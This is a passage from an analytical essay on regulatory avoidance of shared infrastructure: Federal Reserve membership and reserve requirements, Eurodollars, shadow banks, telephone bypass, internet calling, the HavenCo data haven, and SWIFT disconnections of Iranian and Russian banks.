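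Taxpayers bore another part of E, the cost to other people. The Federal Reserve invests the reserves it holds and hands most of its profit to the Treasury. Miller estimated that bank departures since 1970 had cut the Federal Reserve's 1977 earnings by nearly $220 million, and that the Treasury had lost about $100 million after allowing for the taxes it collected on banks' higher profits.

The Federal Reserve and Congress had been trying for 20 years to make membership cheaper. In 1959 Congress allowed cash in a bank's vault to count as reserves again. In 1968 the Federal Reserve let banks calculate their reserves from their deposits two weeks earlier, which made reserves easier to manage. In 1972 it cut the requirement for small banks, which gained least from membership. Goodfriend and Hargraves (1983), in *A Historical Assessment of the Rationales and Functions of Reserve Requirements*,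 interpret all three changes as attempts to slow the departures. Kane writes that the Federal Reserve, competing with state regulators for banks, "dared not view member banks as a subservient clientele". It was also slow to put reserve requirements on new ways of raising money, including borrowing abroad.

### Did the departures do harm?

The Federal Reserve's main argument was about control of the money supply. If every bank must hold 10% of its deposits in reserve, $1 billion of reserves can support at most $10 billion of deposits, so a central bank can limit deposits by limiting reserves. If customers move their deposits to banks outside the rule, total deposits can grow without an increase in reserves. Miller presented staff estimates in which the money supply became harder to predict as non-members' share of deposits rose. He described the results as tentative.

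The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures bank deposits and supervised the state-chartered banks outside the Federal Reserve. Its chairman, George LeMaistre (1978), told a House committee in *Statement on Federal Reserve Membership Act of 1978* that banks leaving the Federal Reserve had not hampered monetary policy. He said the Federal Reserve already set different requirements for different kinds of deposit and sizes of bank, so money moving between two members made its control less precise, just as money moving to a non-member did. According to a simulation he cited by Dennis Starleaf, an economist at Iowa State University, the money supply would have varied more from 1962 to 1972 if the Federal Reserve's requirements had applied to every bank. LeMaistre also argued that the Federal Reserve worked mainly by buying and selling government bonds, which affected members and non-members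 alike.

His agency stood to lose influence if the Federal Reserve gained authority over non-members, so he was no more neutral than Miller. Goodfriend and Hargraves are harder to dismiss as self-interested, because Goodfriend worked for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. They argue that for most of the period the Federal Reserve steered interest rates and supplied whatever reserves banks needed at its chosen rate. Reserves therefore followed deposits, and the reserve requirement did not limit deposits at members or non-members. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve began to target a quantity of reserves instead. But required reserves were based on deposits from two weeks earlier, so the amount banks needed in any given week was already fixed. The Federal Reserve had introduced this lag to keep banks in the system, but it weakened the main reason for wanting them there.

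The doubters had the better evidence on monetary control. Miller also worried that fewer banks could borrow from the discount window before a shortage of cash became an emergency. That worry was sounder, and the studies LeMaistre cited on the money supply did not address it.

### The Monetary Control Act

Congress could discourage banks from leaving by making membership cheaper or by extending reserve requirements to non-members. The Federal Reserve first proposed to make membership cheaper by paying interest on reserves, and in 1978 it suggested that it could do so without legislation. The chairmen of the two banking committees replied that this would be "a blatant usurpation of Congressional powers". The administration was also concerned about the cost to the Treasury. In 1977 and 1978 it said it could accept a loss of $200 million to $300 million a year, but by 1979 it insisted on less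 than $200 million. Goodfriend and Hargraves conclude that Congress preferred to extend reserve requirements to non-members because this would solve the membership problem and protect the Treasury's income.

In March 1980 Congress passed the *Depository Institutions Deregulation and Monetary Control Act of 1980*. Its first title, the Monetary Control Act, required reserves from every commercial bank, savings institution and credit union that was insured or could apply to be. Each had to hold 3% of its first $25 million of checking-type deposits and 12% of the rest. The Federal Reserve could vary the 12% rate between 8% and 14%. The requirement was 3% for businesses' time deposits and zero for individuals'. To prevent evasion, the Act let the Federal Reserve treat any account as a checking account if customers could use it to pay other people, directly or indirectly.

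Under this schedule, the bank with $100 million of checking deposits must hold $9.75 million in reserves. At 8% interest, this costs it $780,000 a year, $138,000 less than Santoni's figure for a member under the old rules. A non-member of the same size would eventually bear the same cost, minus the interest forgone on cash it would have kept in its vault anyway. The Act phased in the requirement for existing non-members, who held one-eighth of the full amount in the first year and another eighth each year after that.

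Banks that had left recently got no such relief. From the day the Act became law, any bank that had been a member on 1 July 1979 and had since withdrawn had to hold the same reserves as a member. A bank that resigned on 2 July 1979 gained nine months at most. Without such a clause, banks would have had a reason to leave during the long debate in Congress to qualify for the eight-year phase-in. In March 1979 the trade newspaper American Banker had reported that up to 300 banks might leave if Congress did not act that year. Congress replaced the clause in 1982.

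The Act also ended the Federal Reserve's free services, requiring it to charge for cheque clearing and its other payment services and to offer them to non-members at the same prices. Any institution holding checking accounts or business time deposits could now use the discount window. After these changes, a bank's duty to hold reserves no longer depended on which services it used.

The Act worked because of that separation. According to DeCarlo and Rose, about 35,000 institutions gained the right to open accounts at the Federal Reserve, but most were slow to use it. By 1992, 53% of non-member banks, 48% of savings institutions and 7% of credit unions had accounts. The rest stayed with their correspondents, which passed their reserves on to the Federal Reserve, and the Federal Reserve still stopped losing deposits. The Texas companies were in a similar position after 2005, because federal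 reliability standards bound them even though their grid stayed separate.

The cost fell mainly on non-members. State banking supervisors also lost the lenient reserve rules that had attracted banks to state charters. The Act lowered members' reserves, which reduced the Federal Reserve's payments to the Treasury, though taxes on higher bank profits made up some of the difference. Santoni looked for the Act's effect in the share prices of 40 bank holding companies between 1974 and 1983. Before the Act, a 1% rise in interest rates (from 10% to 10.1%, for example) cut members' share prices by about 0.5% relative to non-members'. After the Act, while it was still being phased in, the figure was 0.3%. The gap narrowed partly because non-members' shares had become more sensitive to interest rates.

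Selling services also put the Federal Reserve in competition with banks it regulated. An association of cheque printers and a courier company that flew cheques around the country for private banks sued the Federal Reserve, but the courts found that neither had standing.

Congress eventually allowed the Federal Reserve to pay interest on reserves, a solution it had earlier rejected. The payments began in 2008, and in 2020 the Federal Reserve cut the reserve requirement to zero. The disputes are now about gaining access to the Federal Reserve. DeCarlo and Rose describe lawsuits by institutions with unusual charters or no deposit insurance after Reserve Banks refused their applications for accounts. Federal appeals courts have so far upheld the Reserve Banks' right to refuse.

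### Dollars in London

The 1980 Act covered American deposit-takers but exempted deposits "payable only outside the States of the United States". These are Eurodollars, dollar deposits held at a bank office abroad, in Europe or anywhere else.

Suppose a French exporter wants to move $1 million from its New York bank to a London bank. The New York bank deducts $1 million from the exporter's account and adds it to the London bank's account in New York. The London bank then records that it owes the exporter $1 million. No money has left the United States, but the exporter's deposit is now owed by the London bank. American rules on deposits did not apply in London, and the British authorities largely left foreign-currency business alone.

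The Eurodollar market developed in the 1950s and 1960s, and at first the more important rule it avoided was a limit on interest rates. Since the 1930s, the Federal Reserve's Regulation Q had capped the rates that member banks could pay on deposits. In 1969 the cap on large time deposits was at most 6.25%, while three-month Eurodollars paid more than 10% for part of the year. Large depositors moved their money to London, often to branches of the same American banks, and the head offices borrowed it back.

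The reserve requirement gave a smaller but steadier advantage. With a 3% reserve, a New York bank had to raise $103.09 to lend $100. At 10% interest, that money cost the bank $10.31 a year, so its London branch, which had no reserve requirement, could pay up to 10.31% on a $100 deposit for the same cost. On a $10 million deposit, the difference was $31,000 a year. The depositor gave up American deposit insurance, but it covered little of a deposit that size.

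The Federal Reserve responded in the autumn of 1969 with a 10% reserve requirement on increases in banks' borrowing from their foreign branches. The rules later changed six times between August 1978 and November 1980. According to Santoni's summary, the Federal Reserve cut the rate from 4% to zero in August 1978, when it was trying to keep its members. In October 1979 it imposed an 8% requirement on increases in a group of liabilities that included Eurodollar borrowing. This rate rose to 10% in April 1980, then fell to 5% in June and zero in July, before the new Act introduced a flat 3% in November.

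The Act allowed reserve requirements on what a bank's American offices owed to foreign offices, and on loans to US residents made by the overseas offices of banks with a branch in the United States. A London office could still take dollars from anyone and lend them outside the United States without holding American reserves. A foreign bank with no office in the United States could also lend dollars to an American company without holding those reserves.

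The United States would have needed other governments' help to close the gaps. If it had imposed reserve requirements on American banks' London branches, depositors could have moved to British, Swiss or Japanese banks in the same city. In 1979 the Federal Reserve proposed that central banks jointly impose reserve requirements on these deposits. Britain and Switzerland were among the opponents, and the proposal failed.

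The United States then made some of the same exemptions available at home. From December 1981, banks could set up international banking facilities, separate sets of books in their existing American offices. The facilities could take deposits from foreigners and lend to foreigners without reserve requirements or interest caps. Congress had already decided, in Title II of the 1980 Act, to phase out the caps on most deposits by 31 March 1986. In 1990 the Federal Reserve cut the reserve requirement on Eurodollar borrowing to zero.

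Renting a restricted AI chip in a foreign data centre resembles moving dollar deposits to London, because in both cases the rule depends on location and the user moves the activity abroad. But a bank could open a London deposit with a bookkeeping entry, whereas a data centre needs land, electricity and chips that a government may refuse to export. The London banks also still settled large dollar payments through accounts in New York, and this dependence later helped the US government enforce financial sanctions.

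### Kane's regulatory dialectic

Kane thought that the membership problem and the growth of new kinds of deposit were stages of one process, which he called the regulatory dialectic. A rule imposes a cost, and a change in conditions, such as inflation, increases it. Regulated firms and their customers rearrange their business to avoid the cost, and firms the rule doesn't cover take some of that business. Avoidance then creates demand for new rules. Firms that still bear the cost lobby for relief, while others lobby to extend the rule to those who escaped it. Whatever politicians decide, another round of avoidance follows.

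Kane argued that banks can invent new kinds of deposits faster than regulators can respond, because a regulator has to notice the new deposit, decide that it matters and go through the procedure for changing a rule. He concluded that avoiding reserve requirements was cheap and predictable in the long run, and that competition, more than the Federal Reserve, determined how much reserve banks really held. Similarly, Nvidia designed its H800 chip to fall within a US export limit, which the government soon tightened.

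The theory explains the history of Eurodollars well, including the oddly frequent changes in the reserve rate. It is less good at predicting how long a round of avoidance will last or when the process will stop. Banks stopped leaving the Federal Reserve to avoid reserve requirements after 1980, because leaving no longer exempted them. Avoidance continued among people who had never been members, such as savers who moved their money into money market funds. These funds invest in short-term debt and let customers withdraw on demand, but their customers legally own shares, not deposits, so the Act did not cover them. A universal duty has to define the activity it covers, and the next round of avoidance tends to take place just outside that definition.

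### Lending that moved to non-banks

Economists have measured some of this movement in lending since the 2008 financial crisis. *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018) studies American home loans. Shadow banks, which are lenders that take no deposits and so escape most banking regulation, nearly doubled their share of new mortgages between 2007 and 2015, while banks faced tighter rules. Online lenders were also growing, so the rise could have been due to technology.

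To separate the two explanations, Buchak and colleagues compared areas by how exposed their local lenders were to four burdens: higher capital requirements, stricter treatment of the right to collect mortgage payments for a fee, lawsuits over earlier mortgages, and the closure of a federal regulator whose banks then moved to a different supervisor. If regulation mattered, banks should have retreated most where exposure was highest. They did in all four tests, and shadow banks filled part of the gap.

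They then built a model of lenders competing for borrowers, and used it to estimate that regulation accounted for about 60% of shadow banks' growth and technology for about 30%. The comparison between places is stronger evidence than the 60% estimate, which depends on the model's assumptions about why banks became less willing to lend. Some of what the estimate attributes to regulation is also only loosely regulatory. For example, new lenders escaped lawsuits over old mortgages mainly because they hadn't made any of those loans. Shadow banks also still depended on government, because they sold most of their loans to buyers with federal backing.

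Corporate lending shows a similar pattern. *The Rise of Shadow Banking* (Irani, Iyer et al., 2021) used a confidential US register of large loans shared by several lenders. It compared lenders to the same company at the same time, so differences between borrowers could not explain the result. Banks with less capital kept less of their loans, especially loans with higher capital requirements, and non-banks took their place. During the 2008 crisis, loans were less likely to be renewed if the non-banks holding them relied on unstable funding.

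The risk did not always leave the banks, either. In 2013 American regulators pressed banks to lend less to companies that were already heavily in debt. Kim, Plosser and Santos (*Macroprudential Policy and the Revolving Door of Risk*, 2018) found that the largest, most closely supervised banks cut back and non-banks took over much of this lending. The non-banks then borrowed more from banks, possibly to fund the new loans.

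## 1959–2008: telephone bypass, internet calling and an offshore data haven

Long-distance callers in the United States paid a levy that worked much like the reserve requirement on Federal Reserve members. For most of the twentieth century, AT&T (American Telephone and Telegraph) carried nearly all interstate calls and owned the local telephone companies that served most subscribers. More than a thousand small independent companies served the rest. AT&T charged far more for long-distance calls than they cost to carry and used the surplus to help pay for local lines, which kept monthly bills low. A business that made many long-distance calls could escape the levy by routing them around its local telephone company, a practice the industry called bypass.

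### How long-distance callers paid for local lines

The wire between a subscriber and the local exchange costs the same whether the subscriber makes one call a month or a hundred. In 1930 the Supreme Court ruled that because interstate calls also used these wires, part of their cost fell under federal rather than state regulation. AT&T recovered the federal part by charging long-distance callers by the minute, though it could have charged a flat fee. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. Federal Communications Commission* (D.C. Circuit, 1984), the federal part was by then about 26% of the cost of local equipment.

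That share had grown for political reasons. After the Second World War, coaxial cable and microwave radio made long-distance circuits much cheaper but did little to reduce the cost of local wires. State regulators, who answered to local voters, wanted some of the savings. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate telephone service and radio, repeatedly agreed to change the formula in their favour. *Why Local Rates Are Rising* (Johnson, 1983) used AT&T's figures to put the average cost of a line at $26 a month in 1981. Households paid less than $10, interstate callers about $7, and users of other services within the state the remaining $9.

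The subsidy went to rich and poor alike. Johnson, an economist at the Rand Corporation, paid only $4.10 a month for his line and wondered what justified the subsidy. Much of the money for it came from very few customers, since 1% of businesses produced about 40% of the revenue from businesses' ordinary interstate calls. If even some of them left, everyone else's bill would have to rise.

### Private microwave and AT&T's discount

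A microwave system sends calls by radio between towers about 30 miles apart, so its owner does not need a continuous strip of land for poles and wires. Irwin (1964), in *The Communication Industry and the Policy of Competition*, describes how the FCC at first gave regular licences for these systems only to the government and to telephone and telegraph companies. Railroads and power utilities got provisional licences that the FCC could withdraw, and manufacturers had to lease lines.

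In 1959 the FCC let private firms use microwave frequencies above 890 megahertz, in a decision known as Above 890. AT&T had objected that, because it charged the same average price on all routes, firms would build their own systems where service was cheap to provide and lease from AT&T where it was expensive. AT&T's cost per customer would then rise. The FCC doubted that private systems would do much damage, because a company sharing its equipment among many customers should be able to provide a service more cheaply than one customer could alone. In the terms of the opt-out condition, the FCC expected the extra cost of a substitute (K) to keep most firms on the network. That works only if the shared service is priced close to its cost.

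In January 1961 AT&T introduced Telpak, a bulk discount on private lines, which are circuits leased for a customer's own use. According to the D.C. Circuit's *American Trucking Associations, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1967), a customer leasing 240 voice circuits would pay $11,700 a month under Telpak instead of $75,600, a cut of about 84%. A customer with 12 circuits saved about half. Some existing customers received the new price with no change in their equipment.

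The FCC found that only one major private microwave system of the kind AT&T feared was operating. It concluded that competition did not justify the discounts for 12 and 24 circuits. Competition could justify the larger discounts, but the FCC could not tell whether those prices covered AT&T's costs. If they did not, smaller customers were paying to keep the largest from leaving. Large customers therefore gained a lot from the 1959 decision without building their own systems, much as Gehlbach's model of exit predicts for members who can credibly threaten to leave.

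### Calls that leaked into the local network

A firm could avoid the levy without building a microwave system by leasing a private line between switchboards in, say, its New York and Washington offices. An employee in Washington could make a local call to the switchboard there, which would pass the call along the private line to New York, where the other switchboard would dial any local number. The firm paid a flat fee for the line and local rates at each end. It paid nothing towards the federal share of local wires, although the call had used those wires in both cities. Engineers called this a leaky PBX, after the private branch exchange, or office switchboard.

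In 1974 a new long-distance company, MCI, began selling the same arrangement to the public as Execunet. A customer dialled into MCI's network from any local telephone, entered a code and dialled a number in another city. Appeals court rulings in 1977 and 1978 let the service continue and required local companies to connect it. MCI and its competitors at first paid only ordinary business rates for their connections. In December 1978 they agreed to pay more, but still far less than AT&T contributed for the same purpose.

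The private-line customers and MCI had replaced only the overpriced long-distance section of the shared network. They still needed the local wires at both ends to reach anyone outside their own offices, so regulators who could recognise the calls could charge them there.

### Access charges and the break-up of AT&T

On 1 January 1984, under the settlement of a federal antitrust suit, AT&T gave up its 22 local operating companies. The local companies could no longer share AT&T's long-distance revenue internally, so they would have to charge all long-distance companies, including AT&T, for access to local customers. The FCC had adopted a plan for these charges in December 1982, and the main question was how much to collect by the minute.

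In Johnson's example, a firm makes 200 five-minute interstate calls a month. At about 14 cents a minute, it pays $140 a month towards the cost of local wires. The telephone company can provide the firm's access for $26, and a microwave supplier offers an equivalent for $100. The firm saves $40 a month by switching, but the country spends $100 on access that it could have had for $26, wasting $74. The telephone company's other customers lose $114, the amount by which the firm's payments had exceeded the cost of serving it.

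If the microwave service cost $20 instead, the switch would save $6 of real resources. The firm would gain $120, and the other customers would still lose $114. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, called the $20 service economic bypass and the $100 service uneconomic bypass in *Telephone Bypass* (1986). In both cases the firm's bill falls and other customers lose $114, so neither fact shows which kind of bypass has occurred.

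An association of state regulators asked the FCC to refuse permission for uneconomic systems. The FCC replied that it could not identify them, because the same technology might be efficient for one group of customers and wasteful for another. It decided to change the price instead. A firm that pays exactly what its line costs will leave only when the alternative is actually cheaper, so regulators do not have to judge each case.

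The FCC therefore planned to move much of the federal share of line costs from usage charges to a flat monthly charge on every telephone line. Businesses with several lines would pay up to $6 a line from mid-1984. Congress opposed charging households, and the FCC delayed the household charge. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bypass Issue Worries Phone Companies*, homes and single-line businesses began paying $1 a month in June 1985, and the charge was due to double a year later. Subscribers could reduce the flat charge only by giving up a line, not by sending calls another way.

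The state regulators argued in court that the FCC was acting too early and on mostly anecdotal evidence. The FCC answered that bypass is "uneconomic only before the construction of bypass facilities starts". Once a firm has paid for its microwave towers, running them costs little, and a later price cut will not bring the firm back. The Texas power companies were in the same position after 40 years of building a separate grid. The court accepted the FCC's argument in June 1984 and upheld nearly all of the plan.

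### How many customers left?

The best survey of the time, reported in *The Bypass Issue* (Racster, Wong and Guldmann, 1984), drew a random national sample of 700 manufacturing sites and 300 sites of financial institutions, all with at least 500 employees. Of the 561 sites that gave complete answers, 89 (16%) had a bypass system or had at least obtained a bid for one. Fifty-eight had installed their systems since 1980 and only 16 before then. Another 90 sites were considering bypass.

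Price was the most common reason for bypass, and 55% of the bypassers rated it very important. But 17% rated it not important, and nearly half rated flexibility very important. Racster and colleagues preferred to divide bypass into avoidable and unavoidable. They counted a departure as avoidable if it was due to overpricing, or if better service or less regulation could have prevented it. That fits the survey better than the economists' division, because a firm that leaves after waiting months for a data line isn't doing so to escape a levy.

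The 16% figure overstates how much business the telephone companies had lost, because many bypassers had not reduced their use of the companies' services, and some had probably built private systems to handle growth. The General Accounting Office's *Telephone Communications* (1986) later estimated that 16% to 29% of large-volume customers were bypassing and that 19% to 53% were considering starting or increasing bypass. These ranges are too wide to establish how serious the problem was.

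Boeing bypassed the local telephone company with a microwave network between its sites around Puget Sound, which Pacific Northwest Bell said cost it $2 million a year in revenue. Telephone companies supplied most such estimates, and they wanted the FCC to take bypass seriously. In 1984, an FCC computer model put the possible loss at $4 billion, and a model from the local companies' research arm put it at $10 billion. Both models assumed that customers would switch at once to whatever was cheapest, and their developers said the results were not forecasts.

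The local companies' model also predicted that widespread bypass would raise households' average monthly bills, local and long-distance together, from $29.16 in 1984 to $39.36 if nothing else changed, or to $36.78 with a $4 line charge and lower usage charges. The share of homes with a telephone would fall from 92.0% to 88.5% in the first case and 89.4% in the second. Instead the share rose to 92.9%, the highest on record, according to an FCC monitoring report of July 1988.

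Usage charges had come down too. AT&T was to cut its long-distance prices by 11%, or almost $1.9 billion, on New Year's Day 1987, largely because it paid local companies less for access, according to a press report collected by the Congressional Research Service (1987). It is unknown how much bypass the flat charge prevented, because nobody had measured bypass well beforehand. The figures do show that ending part of the subsidy did not drive households off the network, although the main objection had been that it would. The change raised bills for people who made few long-distance calls and lowered them for heavy callers.

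### A surcharge on lines that might leak

The flat charge did not recover the whole federal share, so long-distance companies still paid by the minute for access, and leaked calls still avoided that payment. Local exchanges could not tell whether a call arriving from an office switchboard had started locally or far away. The FCC therefore added $25 a month to most private lines that could leak calls. It based the figure on an estimate of average use, because the exchanges could not measure it. MCI complained that it would pay about $355 for each of its access lines. The court replied that MCI's lines carried far more traffic.

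The surcharge raised less than the FCC had expected. In its 1987 notice proposing new rules, *Amendment of Part 69 of the Commission's Rules*, the agency reported that two telephone companies collected the surcharge on fewer than half of their private lines, and it blamed the exemptions. Companies also objected to measurement, telling the FCC that it would be an administrative nightmare and that they could not measure systems that bypassed them completely.

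A firm could also feed calls into the local exchange over its own microwave or satellite link, but the surcharge did not cover such links because the telephone company had not supplied them. The FCC invited local companies to propose a charge on the ordinary telephone lines attached to these systems. Some companies asked to charge the private link itself, which would have been closer to a universal duty, and opponents called this an unlawful bypass tax. Two bills before Congress in 1983 would have let local companies charge carriers that used alternatives to their lines, but neither became law. Utah went some way towards a universal duty by requiring providers of private bypass systems to register with the state.

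These rules mattered because the FCC had found that most bypassers leased private lines from the telephone companies they were bypassing, rather than owning their links. The $25 surcharge was crude, but the companies could add it to the bills for those lines.

### Internet calling, 2004–2006

The FCC had also exempted companies that processed data over telephone lines from per-minute access charges. It intended the exemption to be temporary and proposed ending it in 1987, but dropped the proposal after computer users protested. Internet providers inherited the exemption in the 1990s. Once internet connections were fast enough to carry speech well, callers could avoid the charges and much other telephone regulation by sending their calls as data.

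In February 2004 the FCC decided not to regulate Free World Dialup as a telephone service. Free World Dialup let its members talk to one another over the internet for free, without using the telephone network. Vonage was harder to classify because its customers plugged an ordinary telephone into a box connected to their broadband line, got an ordinary telephone number, and could call or be called by anyone. In November 2004 the FCC barred Minnesota from regulating Vonage as a telephone company, but it did not decide whether federal law should treat it as one.

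The gap became hard to defend in early 2005, when a teenager in Houston could not reach 911 on her family's Vonage telephone after intruders had shot her parents. In 2005 and 2006, the FCC imposed three duties on "interconnected" services, which carried live conversation over a broadband connection and let customers both make calls to the public telephone network and receive calls from it.

The June 2005 order gave the companies 120 days after it took effect to deliver emergency calls to the right local centre, with the caller's number and address. Customers had to register an address, because an internet telephone works wherever there is a connection. Later that year the FCC extended to these companies a 1994 law requiring telephone companies to build networks that police with a court order can tap. In June 2006 it made interconnected services contribute to the fund that subsidises telephone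 service in expensive areas and for poor households. A company that did not measure its interstate traffic could treat 64.9% of its revenue as interstate. On a $25 monthly plan that was about $16.20, on which the company owed about $1.60 at the contribution rate then of roughly 10%.

Vonage's connection to the telephone network triggered the FCC's rules, so the FCC did not have to settle whether Vonage was a telephone company. Vonage could not give up that connection, because a telephone that could reach only other Vonage customers would have been nearly worthless in 2005. For almost any company that wanted to replace people's home telephones, the value lost by leaving the network (V) was high enough to keep it connected.

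None of the three duties applied to closed services, whose users could call only one another. Police could still ask the broadband provider for the data, but it was of little use if the service had encrypted it. Services that connected to the telephone network in only one direction also fell outside the definition. Skype sold outgoing calls to ordinary telephones and incoming calls from them as separate products, and maintained that neither met the definition. In 2005 the FCC asked whether it should cover one-way services, but it did not extend the emergency-calling duty to outgoing-only services until 2019.

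Leaving the telephone network has also become easier since then. When WhatsApp added voice calls in 2015, it had hundreds of millions of users, so a customer could reach most of the people they wanted without the network. A rule that applies only to services that connect to the telephone network becomes weaker as a closed service grows, because the service has the least need to connect by the time it is large enough to worry a regulator.

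### HavenCo

A group of American entrepreneurs tried to go further and put computers beyond the reach of any government. In 2000 they started the company HavenCo on a wartime anti-aircraft platform in the North Sea, seven miles off the English coast. Grimmelmann (2012) tells its history in *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law*. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, had occupied the platform in the 1960s, moved his family in and declared it the sovereign Principality of Sealand. HavenCo would rent space there for other people's servers. Its founders opposed government censorship of the internet and wanted a "data haven" for material that other countries might suppress.

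The plan depended on other governments leaving Sealand alone. In 1968 an English court declined to hear a case about a shooting from the platform because it stood outside British waters, which then extended three miles. But Britain extended its waters to 12 nautical miles in 1987, and the platform now fell within them. No government recognised Sealand, though its supporters cited as evidence of recognition the passports that foreign officials had stamped and a diplomat's visit during a hostage crisis there in 1978. Grimmelmann noted in *Sealand and HavenCo Part IV*, a post about his research on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, that the governments concerned generally said they had not meant to recognise Sealand.

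HavenCo also needed protection from Sealand itself, but its founders seem to have given this less thought. They had left the Caribbean island of Anguilla partly because they were worried about the law there. On Sealand, their landlord also made the laws, enforced them and ran the only court. The company attracted few customers, most of them gambling sites, and ran short of money. One founder, Ryan Lackey, left in 2002 after falling out with his partners and the Bates family, which then took over the business. Sealand had no independent court where he could press a claim. HavenCo's website went offline in 2008.

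Grimmelmann argues that HavenCo failed because it had too little law rather than too much. The law meant to protect it, on this account, existed only on paper, without the people and institutions that make law work. Many others took the failure as proof that governments always win. Grimmelmann's argument convincingly explains the quarrel with the Bates family. It explains the lack of customers less well, since most firms with legal websites had no reason to pay extra for a server on a platform at sea. In the opt-out condition, B was close to zero for nearly everyone HavenCo hoped to serve. For the few with something to escape, V included courts that would enforce a contract.

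### The connections an outsider keeps

HavenCo also depended on England for fuel, food and staff, and its data travelled by a wireless link to networks on land. A government could have ordered the companies running those networks to cut it off, as it could with a data centre built outside national territory today. HavenCo's rules banned spam and hacking, presumably because the networks that carried its traffic would otherwise have disconnected it.

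No government tried this on HavenCo, so the case shows only that the means existed. Offshore radio, a business Bates had known well, is better evidence. In 1967 Parliament made it a crime for people in Britain to supply the pirate stations, work for them or advertise on them. Most of the stations that broadcast from ships closed that summer, although the ships were still outside British waters. Congress took a similar approach to online gambling companies abroad in 2006. It forbade them to accept payments for illegal bets from Americans and required American banks and card companies to block the money.

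Such rules bind the people who deal with the outsider, so their effectiveness depends on how well those people can recognise it. A bank can check a payment against a list of gambling companies. The local exchange in New York had a physical connection to every leaky switchboard in the city, but the FCC still had to set an estimated charge of $25 a month because it could not identify the calls.

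## 2012–2026: countries cut off from SWIFT build their own payment networks

In March 2012 the European Union ordered SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks, to stop serving the Iranian banks on its sanctions list. Unlike the Texas utilities and the banks that quit the Federal Reserve, the Iranian banks did not choose to leave shared infrastructure. Other governments had to consider that their banks might be cut off next. Russia and China have since built their own networks, which no Western government can order to disconnect them.

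### Messages and money

SWIFT carries messages between banks and does not hold money or manage accounts. Suppose a Turkish importer owes a Korean supplier $1 million, and both companies' banks keep dollars at the same bank in New York. The Turkish bank sends a SWIFT message asking the New York bank to move $1 million from its account to the Korean bank's. The money moves only in the New York bank's books. If the two banks keep their dollars at different New York banks, the New York banks settle with each other through the Federal Reserve or CHIPS, a private clearing network.

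A government can therefore cut a bank off from Swift or from its account in New York. Without Swift, the Turkish bank would still own its dollars but would have to send instructions by a slower and less trusted route. If it lost the New York account, it would have no dollars to send, even with a good messaging system.

Swift itself began as a way to avoid depending on someone else's network. In the 1970s, the First National City Bank of New York (now Citibank) developed a messaging system that it hoped to sell to other banks, according to *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019). European banks and some of its American competitors did not want to rely on a rival, so they built Swift as a cooperative. They put its headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the competition between London and New York.

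When Swift sent its first message in 1977, about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. Each new member made it more useful to the others. In 1997 the European Commission treated Swift as a monopoly and made it open its membership more widely, which brought in more banks. Swift (2025) reported more than 11,500 connected institutions and an average of 53.3 million messages a day in 2024.

### Weaponized interdependence

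The political scientists Farrell and Newman argue against the view that globalisation spreads power widely. They point out that networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because a newcomer gains most by joining where everyone else already is. A state with legal authority over a hub can use it to coerce others, a practice they call "weaponized interdependence".

Such a state can watch the traffic that passes through the hub. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer could see everybody. The state can also shut an opponent out of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Both require laws and agencies that let the state give orders to the hub's operator. The United States, for example, could collect internet traffic through American companies but had few legal means of making those companies cut other countries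 off. Where trade has no hub, as in the oil market, neither effect is possible.

The United States used Swift for surveillance before anyone used it to cut countries off from payments. In 1992 an international anti-money-laundering body asked for access to Swift's records. Swift refused, saying it was only a carrier, like a telephone company. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the same kind of data, and Swift complied. It could not easily resist because it kept a copy of its records at a data centre in Virginia. The programme was secret until the New York Times reported it in 2006. Some European politicians objected on civil liberties grounds, but the EU's governments accepted the arrangement once the United States shared what it found.

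### Iran in 2012 and 2018

In 2010, 19 banks and 25 other institutions in Iran relied on Swift. In January 2012 an American campaign group, United Against Nuclear Iran, wrote to Swift accusing Iran of using the network to finance nuclear weapons and terrorism. On 2 February the US Senate Banking Committee adopted wording that would have let the government punish Swift for continuing to serve Iranian banks. The EU acted in March, and Swift disconnected the Iranian banks under EU sanctions. Its chief executive called the step "extraordinary and unprecedented".

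Reconnection became one of Iran's main demands in the nuclear negotiations, which suggests that what its banks had lost (V) was worth a great deal. After the deal took effect in January 2016, the EU took many of the banks off its list, and Swift reconnected them.

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, but the EU did not, so no European rule required Swift to act. Swift suspended some Iranian banks that November anyway. It describes the decision as regrettable and says it acted to protect the stability of the wider financial system. American law probably explains more. A month earlier, FDD (2018), a Washington think tank, had pointed out in a memo that the president could sanction the banks represented on Swift's board, or Swift's officials, without sanctioning Swift itself. Those banks needed access to dollars, so the United States could pressure a Belgian company that had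 done nothing illegal in Belgium.

### Russia from 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU had Swift disconnect seven Russian institutions and seven of their subsidiaries on 12 March 2022 (Swift, 2022). The EU added more banks that June and again in March 2025. It at first left Gazprombank connected because European companies paid for Russian gas through it, so disconnecting it would have hurt the EU too.

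In July 2025 the EU turned its messaging ban into a transaction ban. Nobody under EU jurisdiction may now do business with the listed banks, whichever network carries the payment instructions, so the ban no longer depends on SWIFT. It resembles the American ban on card payments to offshore casinos.

### Russia's messaging system

Russia's central bank created its own messaging network, SPFS (its Russian initials), in response to the sanctions of 2014 and Western politicians' talk of cutting Russia off from SWIFT after it seized Crimea. No Russian bank lost access to SWIFT under EU rules until eight years later. In October 2014, Vladimir Putin said the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on".

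SPFS has stopped growing. It had 584 members at the end of 2024, 579 a year later and 573 in mid-2026, according to the Russian news agency Interfax (*Число участников СПФС в I полугодии сократилось до 573 организаций*, 2026). Its traffic fell by 11% in 2025, while Swift's *A year of shared progress* (2025) reported double-digit growth for that year. The Russian central bank says SPFS traffic fell because several large banks temporarily exchanged messages through its domestic payment system instead. If so, that traffic did not return to Swift.

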